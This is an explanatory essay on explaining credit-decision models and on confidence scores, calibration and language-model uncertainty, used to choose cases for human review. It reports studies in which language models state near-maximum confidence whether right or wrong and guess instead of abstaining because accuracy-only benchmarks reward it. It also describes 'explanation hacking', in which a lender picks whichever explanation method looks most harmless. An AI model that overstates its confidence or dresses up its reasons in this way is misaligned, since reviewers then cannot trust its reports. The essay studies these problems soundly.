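Written documentation provides information that can't be calculated from a model's outputs, such as the model's purpose and who was missing from the training data. Developers often provide it as a *model card*, a short document that also reports performance. In the electrician's case, the loan officer may have learned about the shortage of self-employed applicants from a model card. Huang and Grote suggest adding summary statistics on the features that the model relies on most, so that people know which ones to ask about.

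### A wrong record and a bad rule

The missed payment is the largest item in the teaching assistant's attribution, so the officer checks the credit report first and finds that the account belongs to a woman with the same name and a different date of birth. When the officer corrects the entry and reruns the model, the applicant's risk falls from 31% to 15% and she qualifies. Subtracting the missed payment's 11 points from 31 would have given 20%, which is still above the cut-off, and the refusal would have stood. The subtraction gives the wrong risk because the 11 points are an average over different orders and compare her record with those of applicants in general, one in eight of whom has a missed payment in this example.

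Freiesleben and colleagues regard a wrong value in an application as proper grounds for reversing the decision when correcting it changes the model's output. Their argument depends on the model being right about the corrected application, which a lender can hardly dispute while it relies on the model.

A local explanation won't always lead a reviewer to an incorrect entry. An attribution is large when a value moves the prediction away from the average, so an incorrect entry that looks ordinary can have an attribution close to zero. If the file lists the teaching assistant as having four years in her job when she has worked there for 15, length of employment may stay at the bottom of the list even though the correct figure would have lowered her predicted risk considerably.

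Counterfactuals have a similar gap. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. A counterfactual exposes the mistake only if it happens to mention that ratio, and they think asking applicants to confirm their records is easier and more reliable. The lender could do this before any case reaches an officer. A global description wouldn't help with the teaching assistant. It might show that missed payments weigh heavily, which is reasonable, but it contains nothing about her file.

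The postcode penalty is harder to spot from one file. An applicant from the area might have "postcode, +4" listed below three larger items, and an officer who reviews 60 cases a month would expect about two from there. Even if she notices the line, she can't tell whether the model adds the same amount for everyone in the area. The partial dependence figures show that it does. To find out whether the penalty is justified, the lender needs repayment records from the area and legal advice on whether the postcode stands in for ethnicity. Huang and Grote note that ZIP codes can do so in highly segregated areas.

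The partial dependence figures don't show which refusals to reverse. Only applicants whose estimate lies between 18% and 22% would qualify without the penalty, so the lender has to rerun the 300 applications one by one. An analyst could also have found the pattern by collecting thousands of local explanations and averaging them by postcode. The difference between local and global therefore depends partly on who sees the explanations, since the officer gets them one at a time.

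Some errors fit neither description. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan. The pattern generally holds because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" gives him a specific claim to dispute, provided he knows enough medicine to see why it fails in his case.

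| Method | What an officer can conclude | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Near this application, predicted risk rises or falls with a feature | Whether this holds for larger changes |
| SHAP | How the gap from the average prediction divides among the features | What the prediction would be with a different value |
| Counterfactual | This particular change would flip the output | Whether the output is wrong |
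| Partial dependence | How a feature moves predictions on average | Whether it decided this case |
| Surrogate tree | Which simple rules reproduce most outputs | Whether this output is an exception |
| Documentation | For whom the developers tested the model, and how well it did | Whether this applicant is one of its errors |

### The FCA's credit experiment

In February 2025, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a test of whether people catch such errors. For *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked them to imagine applying for a credit card. Each participant saw five applicants' profiles, each with the algorithm's decision and an explanation, and accepted or challenged each decision. Participants earned money for correct answers.

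Two of the five decisions were right. In the third, the explanation included a debt collection account that wasn't in the applicant's profile. The other two had flawed logic. One refusal was based entirely on debt collection accounts, despite an income of £180,000 and low use of available credit. The other left out relevant features, including an income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four explanations. The baseline listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants, but omitted how the algorithm used it. The second listed only the features the algorithm had considered, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the share of correct judgements with the baseline and the percentage-point change with each alternative.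 Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Decision | Data list (baseline) | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal from wrong data | 92% | +2* | +2* | 0 |
| Refusal relying on one feature | 77% | −6* | −6* | −18* |
| Refusal ignoring relevant features | 51% | −11* | −15* | −20* |
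| All five | 82% | −3* | −4* | −7* |

Showing people which features mattered helped them slightly with the data error, perhaps because they had fewer entries to compare, but made them worse at challenging bad logic. Belton and colleagues suspect that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it and gave less thought to whether it made sense. Adding the rule to the combined explanation lowered detection of the one-feature error from 71% to 59%, which supports this idea. Yet people who saw any of the three fuller explanations were 4 to 6 points more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and more of them thought they had enough information.

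The wording may have contributed. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) shows that the baseline message included a warning that the algorithm did not always consider everything in the table, while the other messages for the same scenarios did not. This warning could have made it easier for readers to notice that the algorithm had skipped a very high income.

For the lender, the experiment is better evidence about local explanations than about the choice between local and global. Even the decision rule showed only the part of the algorithm's decision tree that applied to the case, so no participant saw the whole model. Participants judged the decisions as applicants, without an officer's training, and three of the five decisions they saw were wrong, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally see. The experiment also used only one example of each error, and one of these,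 a very rich applicant with a debt collection account, is unusual. Still, the result gives the lender a reason to plant errors of logic as well as data errors, since an explanation can help with one kind and do harm with the other.

### Judging fairness from one case or the whole model

A smaller study did compare local with global explanations. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them six predictions of whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. The predictions came from logistic regressions trained on data from Broward County, Florida, which have a known racial bias. Half the participants judged a model trained on the raw data. The rest judged a model trained on adjusted data, which reduced the coefficient for race from 0.177 to −0.036.

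Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation, two global and two local. One global style showed the weight of every feature as a string of plus or minus signs, and the other showed the past outcomes of people in each category, such as each age group. One local style listed the changes that would flip the defendant's prediction, and the other showed the outcomes of defendants with the same details. For two of the six defendants, changing race alone would have flipped the prediction of the model trained on raw data.

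People rated the predictions for those two defendants as less fair, and the gap was wider with local explanations. Listing the changes that would flip a prediction widened the gap significantly more than showing feature weights did (*p* = 0.02), but two other comparisons of a local with a global style were only marginal (*p* = 0.07 in each). Participants also rated the raw-data model as less fair overall, but the analysis did not find that global explanations were better at exposing this model-wide bias. The study therefore gives uneven support for using local explanations for problems in single cases, and the case for global explanations remains largely untested.

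People's fairness ratings depended a good deal on what they already believed. A statement that the prediction would have been different for a white defendant lowered the ratings of people who thought it wrong to use race. It didn't have that effect on the participants, about a third, who considered race a fair factor or were neutral. A global explanation made people who already trusted machine learning even more confident that a prediction was fair. A lender can't assume that two officers will object to the same part of an explanation.

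Dodge and colleagues found 23 test cases in which race flipped the raw-data model's prediction. The model's confidence in these cases averaged 52% and never exceeded 54%. Race had a small weight, so it could change only borderline predictions, just as the lender's postcode penalty changes the outcome only for people near the cut-off. A confidence threshold above 54% would have sent all 23 cases to a reviewer, and the local explanation would then have given the reviewer the reason to object.

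### When explainers disagree

Dodge and colleagues could read the feature weights directly from their regression. With a more complicated model, the reasons given for a prediction depend on the explanation method. Günther and colleagues cite work by Krishna and colleagues (2022), among others, as evidence that different methods tend to give widely different results. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on tabular data, found that no method was best in every condition it tested, and recommends choosing one by its measured accuracy instead of its reputation.

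Some disagreements arise without anyone making a mistake. When SHAP fills in the missing details, it can draw on all applicants or only on those who resemble this one in the details already added. A model might use income and ignore home ownership, in a population where owners earn more. Home ownership then gets a contribution of zero if SHAP draws on all applicants, but is credited with lowering the predicted risk if SHAP draws on similar ones, because learning that someone owns a home raises her expected income. An officer who saw only the second figure could easily conclude that the model rewards home owners.

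Explanations also depend on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can make the same predictions but attribute them to different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, one model may rely on credit card balance and an equally accurate one on total debt, which is correlated with it. A stable ranking, which is the same for both models, must misdescribe at least one of them. Leaving the two features unranked avoids this problem but makes the ranking incomplete.

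A lender, or the company that sold it the model, could abuse this freedom by trying several methods and showing the one that gives the most harmless reasons. Huang and Grote discuss this practice as "explanation hacking". Fixing the method and its settings before the tests with officers would make it harder.

### What attributions cannot establish

Officers and applicants naturally read an attribution as a guide to what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this reading can be badly wrong. In a hypothetical model, predicted risk rises with loan size up to £10,000 and then falls, because past borrowers of larger sums were better off. For someone who asks for £12,000, SHAP may still add 6 points for loan size, because the risk at that size is above average. The officer infers that a smaller loan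 would lower the predicted risk, but reducing the loan from £12,000 to £10,000 raises it.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties. *Completeness* means that the contributions add up to the gap from the average, as the teaching assistant's did. *Linearity* means that if the features don't interact, each one's contribution depends on that feature alone. SHAP has both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two ways a model might behave near an applicant, such as risk rising with loan size or falling with it, there are models that behave in these two ways and give the feature the same attribution. Somebody who has only the attribution therefore can't guarantee to do better than guessing. In terms of error rates:

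share of one behaviour correctly recognised + share of the other correctly recognised ≤ 1

A coin flip reaches that limit. The proof assumes that the model could be any member of a rich class, such as neural networks, and that the comparison data include applicants unlike this one.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and models trained on real data may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP performed close to random guessing. LIME and similar local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data. The problem doesn't arise for linear models. For other models, the remedy is to change the input and run the model again, as the officer did with the missed payment.

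Günther and colleagues ask whether a local explanation reveals anything about the model beyond the output itself. They start with all the models that could have produced the output, then keep only those that would also have produced the explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, measured by how easily its models can fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general, and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general.

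Both become informative when the user knows more about the model, for instance that its trees are shallow or that its output can't change abruptly. A lender could demand that kind of assurance from its supplier, or ask for explanations that hold for a whole region around the applicant. The result also doesn't rule out the officer's use of her attribution, because she only needed to know which line of the file to check first, not how the model treats other people. The attribution still has to identify the right line, and the lender can test this with the feature-removal measure of faithfulness.

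Freiesleben and colleagues ask most directly whether an explanation can show a reviewer that a decision was wrong. In one of their examples, a LIME explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval. Most people would expect the opposite. If that expectation is right, and the formula fits the model well, then the model is inaccurate somewhere near this applicant, though it may still be right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals and for *anchors*, which are sets of conditions that almost guarantee the output for similar cases. They consider an error somewhere nearby too weak a reason to overturn a decision, since most models are wrong somewhere.

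They name three other kinds of evidence that would be strong enough: wrong data, relevant facts that the model never had, and disagreement among equally good models. For example, the lender could retrain its model 20 times, varying the arbitrary choices in training, and find that 13 versions refuse the teaching assistant and 7 approve her. If her data are correct and the lender has no reason to prefer the version it uses, the smaller share, 35%, estimates the minimum chance that her details do not warrant a refusal.

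That argument concerns reversing a decision, and triggering a review requires less evidence. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn the decision. A surprising explanation might well justify 20 minutes of an officer's time without justifying a different answer. Such explanations would have to be fairly rare, though. If thousands of applications a month had odd explanations, the lender's 1,500 reviews would be little better targeted than a random sample.

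### Models that need no separate explainer

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took a more radical position, calling for an end to after-the-fact explanations of opaque models in high-stakes decisions because they can mislead and are often wrong. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so any simpler explanation must misdescribe it somewhere. She would have the lender use a model that people can understand instead. Günther and colleagues give her some support with their conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every case must already be simple.

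Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate when the data are tabular and the features are meaningful. The regression used by Dodge and colleagues weakly supports her. With only five features, it was right about 67% of the time, comparable to reported figures for COMPAS, the commercial system that used the same kind of data. But reoffending is hard to predict by any method, so a simple model had little accuracy to lose, which may not be the case for loan default.

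A readable model removes doubt about whether the explanation is faithful, but it doesn't make a reviewer more likely to question what she reads. The FCA's experiment used a decision tree, one of the most readable kinds of model, and the people who saw the exact rule were the least likely to object when the rule was bad. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar in their apartment experiments with a two-feature regression.

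Rudin's proposal seems stronger for the postcode than for the missed payment. An analyst can read a one-page scorecard, find the postcode penalty and delete it before the lender refuses anyone, without relying on 1,500 alert reviews a month. The lender can estimate the cost of switching by comparing the losses from a scorecard and its present model on the same past loans. If the difference is a few loans a month, the scorecard is probably the better choice. If it is a few hundred, the lender has a real case for keeping the opaque model, and its officers will need a button that reruns the model on a corrected application.

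## Confidence scores and how far they can be trusted

The lender's main trigger for review is the confidence score, whichever model it uses. The refusal of the electrician's application went to an officer because its score was 62%, but the approval based on an income with an extra zero scored 97%, which was too high to trigger a review.

A *classifier* is a model that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". It works out a raw score for each application, for example by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. A fixed formula then turns the raw score into a number between 0 and 1:

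confidence in "refuse" = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−raw score))

The electrician's raw score is 0.49, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.62. During training, the developers' software adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit past applications as closely as possible, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they will fit new ones. The same output can also be reported as a different number. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence between two classes as the gap between their probabilities. For the electrician, that is 0.62 − 0.38, or 24%.

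### Risk, confidence, calibration and ranking

The teaching assistant's 31% was a *predicted risk*, the model's estimate of how likely she was to default, not the lender's confidence in refusing her. If 31% is correct, 69 out of 100 applicants like her would repay, but refusing them all can still be the right policy. A cut-off of 18% makes sense if one default costs the lender about as much as it earns on four and a half good loans.

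*Confidence* that the refusal is right depends on how far off the estimate might be. Suppose the model's errors for applicants like her follow a bell curve, with a typical error of 10 points. Her estimate is 13 points above the cut-off, so there is about a 90% chance that her true risk is above it too. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 19% and a typical error of 4 points, the chance is only about 60%. An officer who sees an unlabelled "31%" on the screen could easily mistake it for low confidence in the refusal.

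To test confidence scores, the lender must also decide what counts as a correct output. It could count an output as correct if a senior underwriter with a complete and accurate file would reach the same decision. This standard also works for refused applicants.

*Calibration* describes a group of outputs, not any one of them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always has 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. *Ranking* is the ability to give wrong outputs lower scores than right ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

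Two scores for the same ten loan decisions show how calibration and ranking can come apart:

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight right outputs | 0.80 each | 0.99 each |
| Two wrong outputs | 0.80 each | 0.96 each |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Score A is calibrated but doesn't help the lender choose which applications to review first. Score B is badly overconfident, and a rule that sent applications scoring below 80% to an officer would send none. But if the lender reviewed the two applications with the lowest B scores, it would find both mistakes.

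Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration once a system is in use. A lender that can review exactly 1,500 of its 10,000 monthly cases has some reason to disagree, because it needs only the ranking to pick the 1,500 with the lowest scores. It needs calibration to estimate how many errors remain among the other 8,500.

### Measuring the gap

An analyst can measure calibration by sorting outputs into bands and comparing the mean confidence in each band with its accuracy. Suppose the lender knew which of one month's 10,000 outputs were right:

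| Confidence band | Outputs | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 600 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 216 |
| 70–80% | 900 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 234 |
| 80–90% | 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 320 |
| 90–97% | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 120 |
| Above 97% | 5,500 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 110 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each band weighted by its share of the outputs:

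ECE = sum over bands of (outputs in the band ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

The weighted average is (600 × 0.02 + 900 × 0.01 + 2,000 × 0.02 + 1,000 × 0.07 + 5,500 × 0.01) ÷ 10,000 = 0.0186, or just under two percentage points.

That average doesn't show how overconfident the model is in the band from 90% to 97%. A lender who trusts the scores in this band expects 50 of its 1,000 outputs to be wrong, but 120 are. No officer sees any of them, because every score in the band is above the 80% threshold. If the lender had promised to leave applications to the model only where at most 5% of outputs are wrong, it would be unknowingly breaking that promise.

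A band can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 200 of those 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and the model is right about 68% of them and 93% of the others. The score is then nearly right for employees but 27 points too high for self-employed applicants like the electrician.

ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bands. With one band for all 10,000 outputs, it would fall to 0.016, although nothing about the model had changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify their choice of bands. They also point out that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving every case the overall accuracy, as score A does. The *Brier score* is harder to game in this way:

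Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one

On the Brier score, where lower is better, confidence score A gets 0.16 and confidence score B gets 0.18. A confidence score that was 1 for every right output and 0 for every wrong one would get a perfect 0. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the separation of right from wrong outputs, so a poor result doesn't show which is lacking.

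The lender wouldn't know whether each of the 10,000 outputs was right, but it could have senior underwriters redo a random sample from each band. Redoing 200 files from the 90–97% band at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours. The measured accuracy would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which is small enough to detect a seven-point gap but not a two-point one.

### Recalibration on held-out data

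An analyst can correct the score without changing the model. She takes *held-out* applications, which the developers did not use for training, and has underwriters establish which outputs were right. She then fits a rule that converts the model's confidence into the accuracy she observed. She needs to test the rule on other applications, since it will look more accurate than it is on the ones she used to fit it.

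The simplest rule corrects each band separately, so 0.95 becomes 0.88. *Temperature scaling* instead divides every raw score by a single number, the temperature, before applying the confidence formula. A confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a raw score of 2.94. Dividing that by a temperature of 1.5 gives 1.96, which the formula converts to 0.88. The same temperature would turn 0.99 into 0.96, although outputs in the lender's top band are right 98% of the time. A single temperature needs less data than a rule for each band, but it can't correct a gap that is mostly in one band. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) cites Guo and colleagues (2017) as evidence that modern neural networks can be sharply overconfident and often need this kind of correction.

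Neither rule changes the order of the scores in the lender's table, so the 1,500 lowest-scoring applications would stay the same. Recalibration could therefore fix score B but not score A. A separate rule for self-employed applicants would change the order. An application from that group with an original confidence of 95% would drop to 68% and go to an officer.

The held-out data must include refused applications, which repayment records don't cover. Underwriters can fill this gap by reassessing a sample of them, but this measures agreement with underwriters, who also make mistakes.

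### Ambiguous and novel cases

Stradiotti and colleagues distinguish two reasons for withholding an output, which NIST's blurred bird and apple illustrate. *Ambiguity* means that the case lies near the boundary between two answers, like a predicted risk of 19% against a cut-off of 18%. *Novelty* means that the case resembles little or nothing in the training data.

A confidence score mostly measures how ambiguous a case is. As with the thin credit file, an officer may do no better on an ambiguous case than the model. A mistake on such a case also costs the lender little, because at a risk of about 18% the lender expects to earn nearly the same whether it approves or refuses. The same mistake may matter much more to the applicant.

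The confidence formula doesn't account for whether the developers had data on similar applicants, so a novel case can get a very high score. Suppose that in the application with the extra zero, each £1,000 of income adds 0.0123 to the raw score for approval, and everything else on the form adds up to −0.33. With the correct income of £30,000, the raw score is 0.04 and the confidence in approval is 51%. With £300,000, the raw score is 3.36 and the confidence is 97%. If nobody in the training data earned more than £120,000, the model has extended a straight line into a range where it has no evidence. The typing error moved the application away from the boundary and outside the range of the training data, so the score rose while the output became less reliable.

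The lender can check separately for cases unlike the training data. In one check that Stradiotti and colleagues use, the software finds the training examples closest to the new case and gives a lower score the farther away they are. An otherwise modest application with an income of £300,000 would score low. Many unusual applications that the model gets right would also score low, so this trigger can use up reviews quickly.

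Novel and ambiguous cases also call for different work. An officer can often settle a novel case by checking the entries or passing it to a specialist, and over time the developers can collect more data on such applicants. More data of the same kind won't help with an ambiguous case. A high confidence score also doesn't show that the model relied on sensible features, since it can reach a confident and correct output through a misleading shortcut.

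### After conditions change

Confidence scores can also become unreliable for familiar cases. Suppose interest rates double. The training data contain thousands of homeowners with variable-rate mortgages, so a new application from a similar homeowner looks ordinary and gets a high confidence score. But the repayment records in the data come from years when borrowing was cheap, so they may not show how likely these homeowners are to repay at the new rates.

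Doku proves that raising a confidence threshold never makes the remaining outputs less accurate, provided that no band of scores is more accurate than the outputs scored above it. The lender's table meets this condition, since accuracy rises from 64% in the lowest band to 98% in the highest. After the rate rise, accuracy might fall to 85% for scores above 97% but stay at 88% in the band below. Raising the threshold from 90% to 97% would then give officers another 1,000 applications to review and lower the accuracy of the rest from 85.5% to 85%.

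In Doku's experiments on film ratings, online shopping and hospital triage, accuracy rose almost steadily with the threshold when the uncertainty came from missing data, such as a new user with few ratings. When he separated older film ratings from newer ones, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings broke this pattern three times, as often as withholding outputs at random did. Measuring disagreement among several models, or accounting for the data's age, reduced this to one or two breaks. Tastes in films may change differently from repayment habits, but a lender would face the same problem with any score that rises with the amount of old data.

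Recalibrating on recent cases helps when the scores are too high but still in roughly the right order. Doku argues that adjusting the threshold won't help if the score reflects the wrong source of error. The lender also has to notice the change. If it set aside 100 random reviews each month, six or seven would normally turn up a wrong output. Even if the error rate doubled, one month's result could look like chance, so the lender would need to combine several months or take a larger sample when it knows rates have moved.

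### Four ways to get a score from a language model

A language model writes text instead of choosing between two classes, so developers have to decide what to count as its confidence. Suppose the lender uses one to find last year's profit in the electrician's tax return, and it answers £31,000.

One source of confidence scores is the model's *token probabilities*. The model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a probability. If the answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99, multiplying them gives 0.68. Longer answers get lower products, so developers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is the fourth root of the product, or 0.91. Both numbers measure how likely the wording is, not whether the answer is true. The model divides probability between "£31,000" and "thirty-one thousand pounds", for example, even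 though they mean the same thing.

The probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and recomputed its token score after different prompts. The score averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The order of the answers changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.57, little better than chance, to 0.76. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed which had the lower ECE, token scores or stated confidence. If the lender rewords its prompt, it has to test its threshold again.

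*Stated confidence* is the percentage that a model writes when a prompt asks how confident it is. It works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities, but the percentage is itself generated text. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Uncertainty in their token probabilities separated right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence did.

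A model may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Reading that signal and steering the stated confidence towards it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. A lender that rents a model over the internet usually can't do this because it has no access to the model's internals.

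Some larger models do much better. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Picking one of the four options at random with 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it. Five models did worse than the random baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367.

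The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score matched that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. A model can also lower its Brier score by knowing more answers, so the ranking doesn't measure calibration alone. The weaker models' results are more informative because they show that a lender can't assume a stated percentage is usable just because the model is recent. Flash-Lite was among the newest Google models in the test.

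A third way is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten are £31,000, the confidence is 70%. A variant in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the most common answer and averages the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) for calibration reduced this variant's ECE from 17.6 to 9.7 points on the kind of questions used in the fine-tuning, and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on other kinds.

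Counting works for a number or a multiple-choice letter but not for sentences, which can agree in meaning and differ in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a measure that deals with this:

1. Ask the model the question ten times.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
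3. Work out each group's share of the answers.
4. Calculate how spread out the shares are:

semantic entropy = − sum over groups of (share × ln share)

Suppose seven of ten answers mean £31,000, two mean £37,000 and one means £3,100. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80. It would be zero if all ten meant £31,000, however they were worded, and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. The lender would still have to use held-out answers to convert these values into probabilities of being right.

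Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.69. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now several generations old. The software can also group answers incorrectly, as when it separated answers that gave the launch of a television service as "1998" from those that gave "1 October 1998" and raised a false alarm.

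Comparing repeated answers reveals only errors that vary between them. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect what they call *confabulations*, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they acknowledge that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. If a smudge on the tax return makes the 3 look like an 8, the model may read £81,000 all ten times, giving a semantic entropy of zero. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

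Developers rarely publish figures that would help the lender choose among these methods. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they call this an illustration, not a full survey. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include such results, which showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, and less so after reinforcement learning.

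### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A language model can also *abstain* by answering "I don't know", and the lender can use that answer as a trigger for review. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models abstain too rarely because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Only one of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

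"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains why models have so much to guess about. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that a model with only its initial training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because there is no pattern it could use to work out a missing one. These birthdays are the language-model equivalent of novel cases.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

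| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than the other model but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The other model's willingness to abstain is a clear improvement, but more than half of the answers it did give were wrong. An organisation that reviewed only the model's abstentions would miss all of these errors.

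Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the test and penalising each wrong answer by *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 75% means a penalty of three points, and the lender's 80% threshold would mean a penalty of four.

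In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried the idea on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple agreement check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. The table shows results from ordinary prompts that don't mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

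| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones for every model, which makes it a promising trigger for review. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison of the companies' models.

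Telling the models the scoring rules did not make them cautious enough. When the prompt set out scoring equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had abstained every time. A lender therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" to enforce its threshold.

The argument about incentives is plausible, and the figures show that accuracy-only grading can favour the less trustworthy of two systems. But Kalai and colleagues did not test whether new grading rules would lead developers to build better calibrated models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration score next to every accuracy score, which would at least let buyers compare systems on both.

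### Does a percentage promise too much?

A figure such as 62% arguably gives false precision, because the difference between 62% and 64% means nothing. Retraining the electrician's model with different arbitrary choices might have produced 57% or 66%, and a temperature of 1.5 would turn 62% into 58%. The number also describes a group of outputs with similar scores, while the officer is reviewing one man's file.

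The lender can avoid false precision by showing a score band with its test result, such as "about six in ten outputs with scores like this were right". Officers may react to that differently than to a percentage, but it is no more precise than the lender's measurements support.

The objection is much weaker against using scores to choose cases for review, because that choice depends on the order of the scores. In the lender's table, the 1,500 outputs with the lowest scores include 450 of the month's 1,000 wrong ones, while a random 1,500 would include about 150. Errors of a few points in individual scores would move some applications across the cutoff for review, but most of that advantage would remain.

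This reply holds only if the lender has tested the score on its own recent cases. Kim and Kang's token scores ranked answers barely better than chance after a bare question, and Doku's count of past ratings did no better than random once time had passed. An untested score could be just as poor. In that case, the lender would do better to draw its 1,500 reviews at random, which would at least give it an unbiased estimate of how often the model is wrong.

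## Choosing the confidence threshold and routing cases to people

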